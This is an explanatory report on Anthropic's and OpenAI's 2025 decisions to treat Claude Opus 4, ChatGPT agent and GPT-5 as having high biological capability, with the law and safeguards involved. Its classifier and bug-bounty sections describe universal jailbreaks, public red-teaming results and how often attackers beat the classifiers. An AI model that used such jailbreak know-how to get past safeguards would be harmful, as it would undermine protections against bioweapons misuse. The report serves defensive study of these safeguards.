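# AI developers' high biological capability declarations of 2025 and the US and UK government response

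## What the companies declared and what the law required in 2025

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn a good deal of biology and chemistry from the text they train on. Most uses of that knowledge are harmless, and many are valuable. But developers have worried for several years that a capable enough model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In 2025 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, decided for the first time that they could not dismiss this possibility for a product they were about to release. Each issued a declaration: a public statement that the developer treats a model as having reached, or possibly reached, a level of biological capability at which stronger safeguards are due. There were three declarations in under three months:

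- 22 May 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, the third level on the company's scale of safeguards. All its earlier models had carried only the second.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for a user, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It was the first OpenAI product in that class, as Fortune (2025) reported.
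- 7 August 2025: OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High too.

Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous in this way. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the new protections. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on tests and safeguards published at launch, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, uses almost identical wording. Both companies acted under uncertainty, following policies they had already published.

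### Safety frameworks and uplift

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a safety framework, a policy centred on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework in September 2023. The version that governed Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the model's release. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025.

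Both companies set these thresholds before they have a model that reaches them, partly because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy, but that systems able to create severe risks would soon need protections planned well ahead. A company that sets a threshold after finishing a model may also be tempted to put it just above that model's capabilities so it can ship the product. A threshold set earlier is harder to move without someone noticing. Anthropic also committed to pause training in some circumstances and to warn its staff that such pauses might come.

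Anthropic's advance commitment, however, covers only the threshold, not the test for it. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying evaluations ahead of time, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious. Its staff must instead make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below the threshold. If they succeed, which is called a rule-out, the existing safeguards can stay. If they fail, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. That is why the company could apply its ASL-3 Standard to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model was over the threshold.

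OpenAI's procedure leaves more to judgment. The company sets scores on automated tests that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI also committed to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. This rule is softer than Anthropic's because it requires OpenAI to prepare safeguards but does not by itself require it to treat an uncertain case as a positive one. In July and August, OpenAI chose to treat uncertain cases as positive anyway.

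Both companies are trying to detect uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. As a hypothetical example, if volunteers with ordinary web search scored 30 out of 100 on a planning exercise and similar volunteers who also had a model scored 45, the uplift would be 15 points, or a factor of 1.5. An exam score alone is fairly weak evidence of risk, because a model can pass a hard biology exam and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have given the same answers just as quickly.

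The thresholds focus on uplift to novices because novices are numerous. Anthropic reasoned that a model able to help them "could greatly increase the number of actors" capable of this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. Anthropic uses "novice" to mean someone with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who has funding and up to a year to spend but starts without specialist expertise.

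### Two thresholds compared

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's is High capability in its "Biological and Chemical" category.

| | Anthropic's CBRN-3 | OpenAI's High |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
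| Help with what | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Compared with | Online resources as of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| What the developer must then do | Meet the ASL-3 Standard for both deployment and security | Have safeguards against misuse before external release, and tighter security |

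The two definitions describe much the same person but differ more on which weapons they cover. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its formal thresholds to a list of subjects for further research, arguing that the essential information is classified and the physical barriers are high. It also gives biology priority over chemistry and uses biological tests as the indicator for the whole category, so in practice both companies' decisions in 2025 were mostly about biology.

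Neither company specified in numbers how much help from a model would count. Experts could reasonably disagree about what "significantly" and "meaningful" mean, and Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of capabilities that would trigger stronger protections, and it planned to share that list with government AI safety institutes. Its public wording is also slightly inconsistent. The main text sets the threshold at help to create or obtain "and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix refers to obtaining, producing "or" deploying one. Under the appendix wording, a model that helps with a single stage would count, which makes the threshold considerably lower. OpenAI was more exact about the harm, defining an event as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars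 in economic damage.

OpenAI measures a model's uplift against what was available in 2021, and Anthropic measures it against what was available in 2023. If testers instead compared each new model with what was available the year before, every step might look small while the total grew large. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but is awkward to test against, because testers cannot give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021. Anthropic conceded that its own comparison "is hard to make in practice". Because OpenAI's baseline year precedes the launch of ChatGPT and Anthropic's follows it, the same model could in principle show more uplift under OpenAI's definition.

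### American and British law

No US or UK statute required either company to make these declarations or to add the safeguards that went with them. The closest thing to a US federal rule had been President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which created requirements for developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. According to SC Media, the reports were to cover the developers' plans, their cybersecurity measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (according to a note to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces), four months before the release of Claude Opus 4. A further order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

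For developers, the loss of the order removed only reporting requirements. Even under the order, a company that had sent in worrying test results could have released its model without further safeguards. Anthropic promised to continue some of the reporting by notifying a relevant US government body whenever a model needed more than the second level of protection.

Congress had not replaced the order with legislation. As of 4 June 2025, between the first declaration and the second, no federal law established broad regulatory authority over AI, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that this was still the case in November 2026. It identifies one federal biosecurity regime with enforceable penalties, the Federal Select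 Agent Program, but that program covers certain biological agents and toxins, so it does not apply to a chatbot's answers. State laws on disclosure by frontier developers came later.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a public body, had the skills to test frontier models but no statute to enforce. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models cited UK AISI as an example of good recruitment, while remarking that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

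Both countries did have promises from companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But the document calls these "voluntary commitments" and contains no penalty for a company that ignores them. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), classes them as guidance.

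### The European exception

It would be wrong to conclude that the companies faced no legal requirement anywhere. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5. The heavier ones concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must:

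- evaluate it with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse;
- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it.

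The Act covers weapons risks. Its preamble, as quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those needing attention, including the ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered" for weapons development. A similar concern underlies both companies' thresholds.

Whether the duties applied to a given declaration depends on when the model first became available on the EU market. Article 111 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* page sets out, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model on the market before 2 August 2025. Claude Opus 4, released in May, had that grace period. ChatGPT agent also had it if OpenAI had made the underlying model available in the EU before 2 August 2025. GPT-5 was released too late to qualify. It very probably belonged to the systemic-risk class, because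 the drafters of the EU code had just named OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus as examples, and OpenAI presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI very likely had a legal duty to assess and mitigate the risk that GPT-5 would make biological weapons easier to obtain. The Act did not require the company to use the label "High" or to adopt any particular safeguard. Nobody could enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers began. Until then, its AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls "technical compliance dialogues". If a mandate is a legal duty that a public body can enforce, the EU did not have one until August 2026.

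On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that providers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as signatories. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also keep a framework that sets out tiers of risk and the protections required at each tier, which is roughly what the two companies had already written for themselves. A safety framework that was optional under American law could therefore serve in Europe as evidence of legal compliance.

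This makes OpenAI's motives in August hard to determine. The company cited its own Preparedness Framework as its reason for treating GPT-5 as High. It had done the same for ChatGPT agent before the European duties began, which suggests that the framework was the main reason, but it also knew that the duties were coming.

### Four questions for a voluntary system

The developers' own policies were the only rules that had much practical effect on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Whether such policies can substitute for a mandate depends on four questions.

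1. Does the arrangement cover every relevant developer? A company's policy binds that company alone. In a comparison of eight leading developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives safety frameworks for five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, under its earlier name of Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments. A law can reach companies that would rather not take part, at least within its own market. Meta is absent from the Commission's list of code signatories, but it must still comply with the Act by some other means if it offers a qualifying model in the EU.

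2. Does an outsider check it? At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is below a threshold. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures and not whether it had reached the right answer. At OpenAI the company's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with oversight from a board committee, and OpenAI offered outside testing of capabilities only where it judged that a release warranted it and "when available and feasible". Under either policy a developer could misjudge its own model without any outsider being in a position to overrule it.

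3. Does it last when it becomes costly? Both policies contain an exit. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI allowed itself a similar adjustment, on condition that it announced the change, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed more protective than the rival. There is some sense in this, because one company's restraint achieves less once another is selling the same capability unguarded. It does mean that the least careful developer can influence how careful the others remain. The policies are also easy to rewrite: the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five new versions between February and July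 2026, although a revision need not be a weakening.

4. Does a breach have consequences? Employees of both companies can report suspected violations internally, and both companies promised, in the same words, "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Neither policy gives an outside body the power to impose a penalty. The European rules now do. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and require measures to reduce its risks. It can also ask a provider to withdraw the model, and it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

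## Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, where the main protection against weapons misuse is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both models and gives most of the public evidence for treating them differently.

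That evidence is almost entirely biological. For chemical risks, Anthropic relied on analysis by UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, and ran no evaluations itself. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration and did not publish the results. Both institutes also tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic's account of that testing includes no findings.

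### Why Anthropic did not wait for a finding

Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below the capability threshold, which was enough to require the ASL-3 Standard under its policy. But the company had already planned to use the stronger safeguards before it had the full evaluation results.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the plan dates from just after the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model. That model fell well short of the threshold but showed some improvement on biological tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. It decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not that model reached the threshold. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them, and it preferred to start early because it expected the first versions to need a lot of correction.

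Testing is also slow, and Anthropic found that it takes longer the closer a model is to a threshold. A company that insisted on knowing which side of the threshold a model was on would have to delay the model or release it under weaker protections while testing continued.

In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the TIME journalist Perrigo quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that in unclear cases "we want to bias towards caution". Kaplan based this on the size of the possible harm, saying that most things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. If Anthropic applied the safeguards unnecessarily, some legitimate users would lose useful answers and the company would pay for extra computing. If it wrongly withheld them, the harm could be vastly greater. This difference justifies acting on a fairly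 small probability of danger, though it does not determine how small that probability can be.

Once the safeguards existed, Anthropic also had a commercial reason to launch with them. Claude's annualized revenue exceeded $2 billion, and Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic did not want to affect its customers. The safeguards let the company launch the model without resolving the question. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution meant holding back a product.

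Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the evaluations, and a separate team criticised its report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. The evaluators tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training. Some were helpful-only models, with the refusal training removed so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. As a precaution, Anthropic included the scores of all the snapshots in its internal report, so the decision did not rest on the final versions alone.

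### The acquisition-planning trial

A controlled trial with human participants came closest to measuring uplift directly. Groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, and could use its research tools and its "extended thinking" mode, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

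| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

From its threat analysis, Anthropic had concluded that uplift of 2.8× or less in this kind of trial would keep risk acceptable, while 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged it close enough to that limit that it could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard.

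That seems right given the size of the trial. The uplift figure is a ratio, and its denominator, the control group's score, is low and uncertain. If the true average with Claude Opus 4 were at the bottom of its reported range, 50%, and the control average were at the top of its range, 38%, the uplift would be about 1.3×. If the averages were at the opposite ends, 76% and 12%, it would be about 6.3×. The reported ranges are therefore compatible with fairly modest help and with a result well above the 5× limit.

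The range from 1.3 to 6.3 is an illustration, not a confidence interval, because it pushes both averages to opposite extremes at once and Anthropic's description of the trial does not define the ± figures. They may be standard deviations, which measure the spread between individual participants. If so, the average for a group of nine would be uncertain by only about four points. Shifting each average by that amount gives roughly 2.0 to 3.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.3 to 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 would then stay below 2.8× and Opus 4 might not, which is the distinction Anthropic drew.

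No model could have reached the 5× limit in this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since the largest possible gain was 75 points. The gain with Claude Opus 4 was 38 points. The trial could support a rule-out or leave the question open, but it could hardly have shown that a model was over the upper limit.

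Every participant's plan contained critical failures, with or without Claude. This is probably the trial's strongest evidence against serious danger, since it suggests that nobody produced a plan that would have worked as written. However, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports substantially fewer critical failures in plans written with the Claude 4 models than in plans from the internet-only group.

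To make a weapon from a written plan, someone would also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction has finished. Anthropic accepted that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real events, but said it kept a similar limit to be conservative. It was also unsure how much of the uplift in a test carries over to the real world, and its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model.

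In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude. The internet-only participants also did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts assume. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle either point.

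### Tests that pointed in different directions

In most of the other tests, Anthropic scored the models directly, without volunteers, and compared the results with thresholds it had set for each test.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | Rule-out below 0.50, rule-in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Rule-out below 0.50, rule-in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
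| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level on all four sets | Near human level on three | Human level or better on three |

A rule-in, the opposite of a rule-out, is a result high enough to indicate that the model has the dangerous capability. Claude Opus 4's result on the first virology task was a rule-in. The virology tasks were the most demanding of the automated tests because the model had to work through a long process with software tools and get every subtask right. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte and the specialist organisations SecureBio and Signature Science. On the second task, Opus 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, where Anthropic's rules required further evaluation.

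Both measures allowed the model five attempts, and a novice who received five different answers might not know which to trust. The improvement over earlier models also came mainly from the computer-based design part of the tasks and much less from the laboratory protocols, where a novice would arguably need the most help. However, the version with normal safety training outscored the helpful-only version on the first task, so refusal training evidently did little to lower its score there.

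The results on the knowledge questions, by contrast, were somewhat reassuring. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of novices, people with relevant degrees, and experts with doctorates. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, far below the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than the two previous Claude models. But Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable, so a difference of one question means very little.

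The image-based virology test was no longer informative, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already scored above the expert average and Anthropic had still judged that model safe to release at the second level. In another test, SecureBio examined whether the models could get around the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on customers' orders. No model completed the task from start to finish.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models directly to find where they might help an attacker. This exercise had no numerical pass mark. The experts reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several of Anthropic's outside testers described the model as qualitatively different from any they had tried before.

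No single result decided the matter. The virology tasks and expert interviews raised concern, the knowledge questions did not, and the planning trial fell just inside the acceptable range. Together, the results could not establish whether the model was dangerous, and Anthropic's policy required the company to show that it was not.

Anthropic's policy also required it to check that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next level up, the ASL-4 Standard, whose biological threshold concerns substantial help to state weapons programs. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far from that threshold. A bioengineering expert spent two days with helpful-only versions and found them about as capable as Claude Sonnet 3.7. All the models scored clearly below the threshold score on four of six computational biology tests.

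### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the second level

Claude Sonnet 4 was only slightly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on most of these measures. Its uplift was 1.70×, compared with 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Deloitte's experts found the two models similar and both clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic had already released Sonnet 3.7 at the second level, so it was consistent to release Sonnet 4, which posed little extra risk, at the same level.

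This case has two weaknesses. First, participants in the planning trial used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic said was probably less capable than the final model, so the 1.70× figure may be too low. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Second, Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, and needed to score below 0.50 to meet the rule-out line. Anthropic emphasised that both scores were below the rule-in line, which is an easier standard to meet.

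The conclusion was still reasonable because the expert interviews and the planning trial agreed, and the snapshot would have had to be much weaker than the final model to hide an uplift of 2.8×. But the rule-out for Sonnet 4 was an overall judgment based on several imperfect tests, not a clear pass on each.

### The classifiers

The ASL-3 Standard includes deployment measures to make the model hard to misuse and security measures to make its weights hard to steal. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtained a copy of them could run the model without Anthropic's protections.

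Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the kind of misuse that Anthropic concentrated on for deployment. A novice would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To keep getting them from a model trained to refuse, the novice would need a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that works reliably across many harmful requests. The jailbreak would also have to work without making the model's answers vague or inaccurate. When Anthropic wrote the standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them.

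The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what the user writes and what Claude produces and can block an exchange as it happens. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written description of what to allow and what to forbid. The method has three steps:

1. Staff sort possible uses into those they prohibit, those that may be legitimate but are relevant to the threat, and those that are clearly harmless.
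2. A language model writes a large number of example requests and answers for each category, varied in language and style.
3. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples, so that they learn to block the harmful ones and let the others through.

The middle category matters because ordinary biology resembles dangerous biology in many ways. A classifier that blocked all of biology would be easy to build but would make the model useless to medical researchers.

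Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how well the approach worked before the company used it in a product. In the first experiment, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, despite a reward of up to $15,000. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

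Anthropic then tested an improved, more practical version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the attempts' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but four of the 339 participants who got past the first question eventually got past all eight. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. The successful attackers needed an average of about 50 hours each. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough, help that a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also left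 the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have repaired them in a real product.

None of these experiments tested the classifiers that eventually guarded Claude Opus 4. The release versions were smaller, and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they could have been weaker. Anthropic tested them separately:

- They blocked every item drawn from an internal trial about planning a biological attack.
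- They blocked 99.7% of some 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.
- They blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked in earlier outside testing. The older system that had survived thousands of hours of attack blocked 93.1% of the same set.
- They blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the items in two research benchmarks. Anthropic had not expected to block everything here, because the benchmarks' designers had left out the most hazardous questions.

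The high percentages are encouraging, but they measure performance against attacks that Anthropic already knew about. A new kind of attack could succeed much more often, and an attacker can keep trying until something works.

Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help anyone. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to write a plan for acquiring a virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied a working jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. Anthropic inferred that the jailbreak had badly degraded the model's answers,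 but warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do so. With eight people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the method. UK AISI, CAISI and the organisation FAR.AI attacked versions of this successor in testing.

### Finding and repairing failures

Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed, so the standard includes several ways to discover and fix them.

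Offline monitoring uses more powerful classifiers to examine conversations after they take place. These can be more accurate than the real-time classifiers because nobody is waiting for an answer, but they cannot stop a harmful reply from reaching the user. They are mainly useful for measuring how often the real-time system fails. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

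The bug bounty paid people to report universal jailbreaks instead of using or selling them. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 and were higher for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. By launch, the program had uncovered one universal jailbreak, according to Perrigo. Anthropic paid the finder $25,000 and fixed the weakness.

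When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, its rapid response process uses a language model to generate many variations on it, and the company retrains a classifier on those examples. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on the first half of the attacks cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The share of harmless questions wrongly blocked in one set of advanced biology questions also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%. False alarms have remained a problem, and Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier of a newer model, Fable 5, to block fewer harmless requests.

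Some researchers have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology. Anthropic can exempt them from certain classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, information security and record of following the rules. It continues to monitor these users and can switch the classifiers back on. An attacker could exploit an exemption by deceiving Anthropic or stealing an exempt customer's credentials, but Anthropic considered this unlikely.

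Overall, it expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That would be a great improvement on constant availability and would seriously disrupt a project that needed weeks of help, but it would be much less of an obstacle to someone who needed help for only an afternoon.

### Protecting the weights

The security half of the standard consisted of more than 100 new controls, many of them common at other companies that take security seriously. For example, an employee who wants access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company computers also block unapproved software. At launch, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range expected under the standard.

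Anthropic also began limiting the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, a control more specific to AI. The files are very large, so copying them over a slow enough connection takes a long time. A hypothetical one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours to copy at ten megabytes per second, which gives security staff time to notice unusual traffic and stop it. Anthropic described the limits in May 2025 as preliminary. It had not yet reached rates at which theft without detection would be very difficult, but it expected to.

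### What the safeguards were not meant to stop

The safeguards were narrower than the CBRN-3 threshold that triggered them, because the real-time classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. For the other kinds, Anthropic relied mainly on the model's ordinary refusal training and usage monitoring. Several other things were outside the standard's aims or at its edges:

- **Less destructive biological weapons.** Kaplan told Perrigo that some such weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse of that kind.
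- **Isolated facts and isolated failures.** The measures did not aim to keep users from single pieces of commonly available information, or to defeat jailbreaks that are not universal, as Anthropic explained in its announcement.
- **Brief or unexpected kinds of help.** Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance, or who took a different route to a weapon from the ones it had studied.
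- **The most capable thieves.** The security controls were not designed to keep out state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or sophisticated insiders, a group that Anthropic had excluded more broadly in a policy revision eight days before the launch.

Concentrating on the most likely route to the worst outcome is reasonable, particularly when wider blocking would interfere with legitimate science. But the choice depends heavily on Anthropic's assumption that novices need sustained help, and the company said it was still uncertain about this after consulting outside experts. A novice might, for instance, get a good plan quickly and then carry it out over months without the model.

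The standard requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them, and it concluded that it had done so. It conceded that the wording could also require protection against unlikely paths, or safeguards that never fail, but considered the burden of that disproportionate. Some interpretation was necessary because complete reliability is probably unattainable, but Anthropic was interpreting a standard it had written and judging its own compliance.

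Anthropic called the decision provisional and reserved the right to reverse it. If further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could remove or adjust the safeguards and return the model to the second level. A company that could never reverse a precaution might be slower to take one. In September 2025 the classifiers were still in place, and Anthropic still described them as a precaution. At that time they covered only the Claude Opus 4 family.

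## OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, June to August 2025

On 18 June, a month before its first declaration, OpenAI forecast in a blog post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that upcoming models would reach High capability, and listed the safeguards it was preparing. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some successors of o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in April, to reach that level. He worried mainly about novices reproducing threats that experts already understand, and did not think that models could yet create entirely new ones.

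Heidecke also said OpenAI needed "near perfection" in catching misuse. He said neither 99% accuracy nor one error in 100,000 would be enough, and that human reviewers had to be able to step in quickly when the automated systems missed something.

OpenAI had come close to a declaration in April. In the system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, it wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected to cross the threshold soon. The models could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which OpenAI considered a limited risk because those experts already have most of the knowledge they need. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached the High threshold. OpenAI still put early versions of its new safeguards on o3, and said in June that this had helped it improve the technical systems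 and fix problems in human review. By the first declaration in July, much of the safeguard system had been running for about three months.

### Two reasons for the same label

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier products, one that operated a web browser and one that carried out long research tasks. It was only slightly better at biology than earlier models, but those models were already near the threshold for High capability. OpenAI argued for treating the agent as High because a series of gains could push a model over the threshold even if each recent gain looked minor. A developer that checked only whether each new model was much more dangerous than the last might never find reason to act.

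Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media. He argued that materials are less of a barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). An agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap. Despite the uncertainty, Barak thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without extensive safeguards.

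Three weeks later, OpenAI gave a different explanation for GPT-5. It wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates, which might be more capable. With safeguards already on GPT-5, OpenAI could release a stronger version without rushing to build new protections, and its staff would have had practice running them. OpenAI probably also wanted to prevent users whom ChatGPT agent refused to help from switching to a less protected GPT-5, although it did not give this reason.

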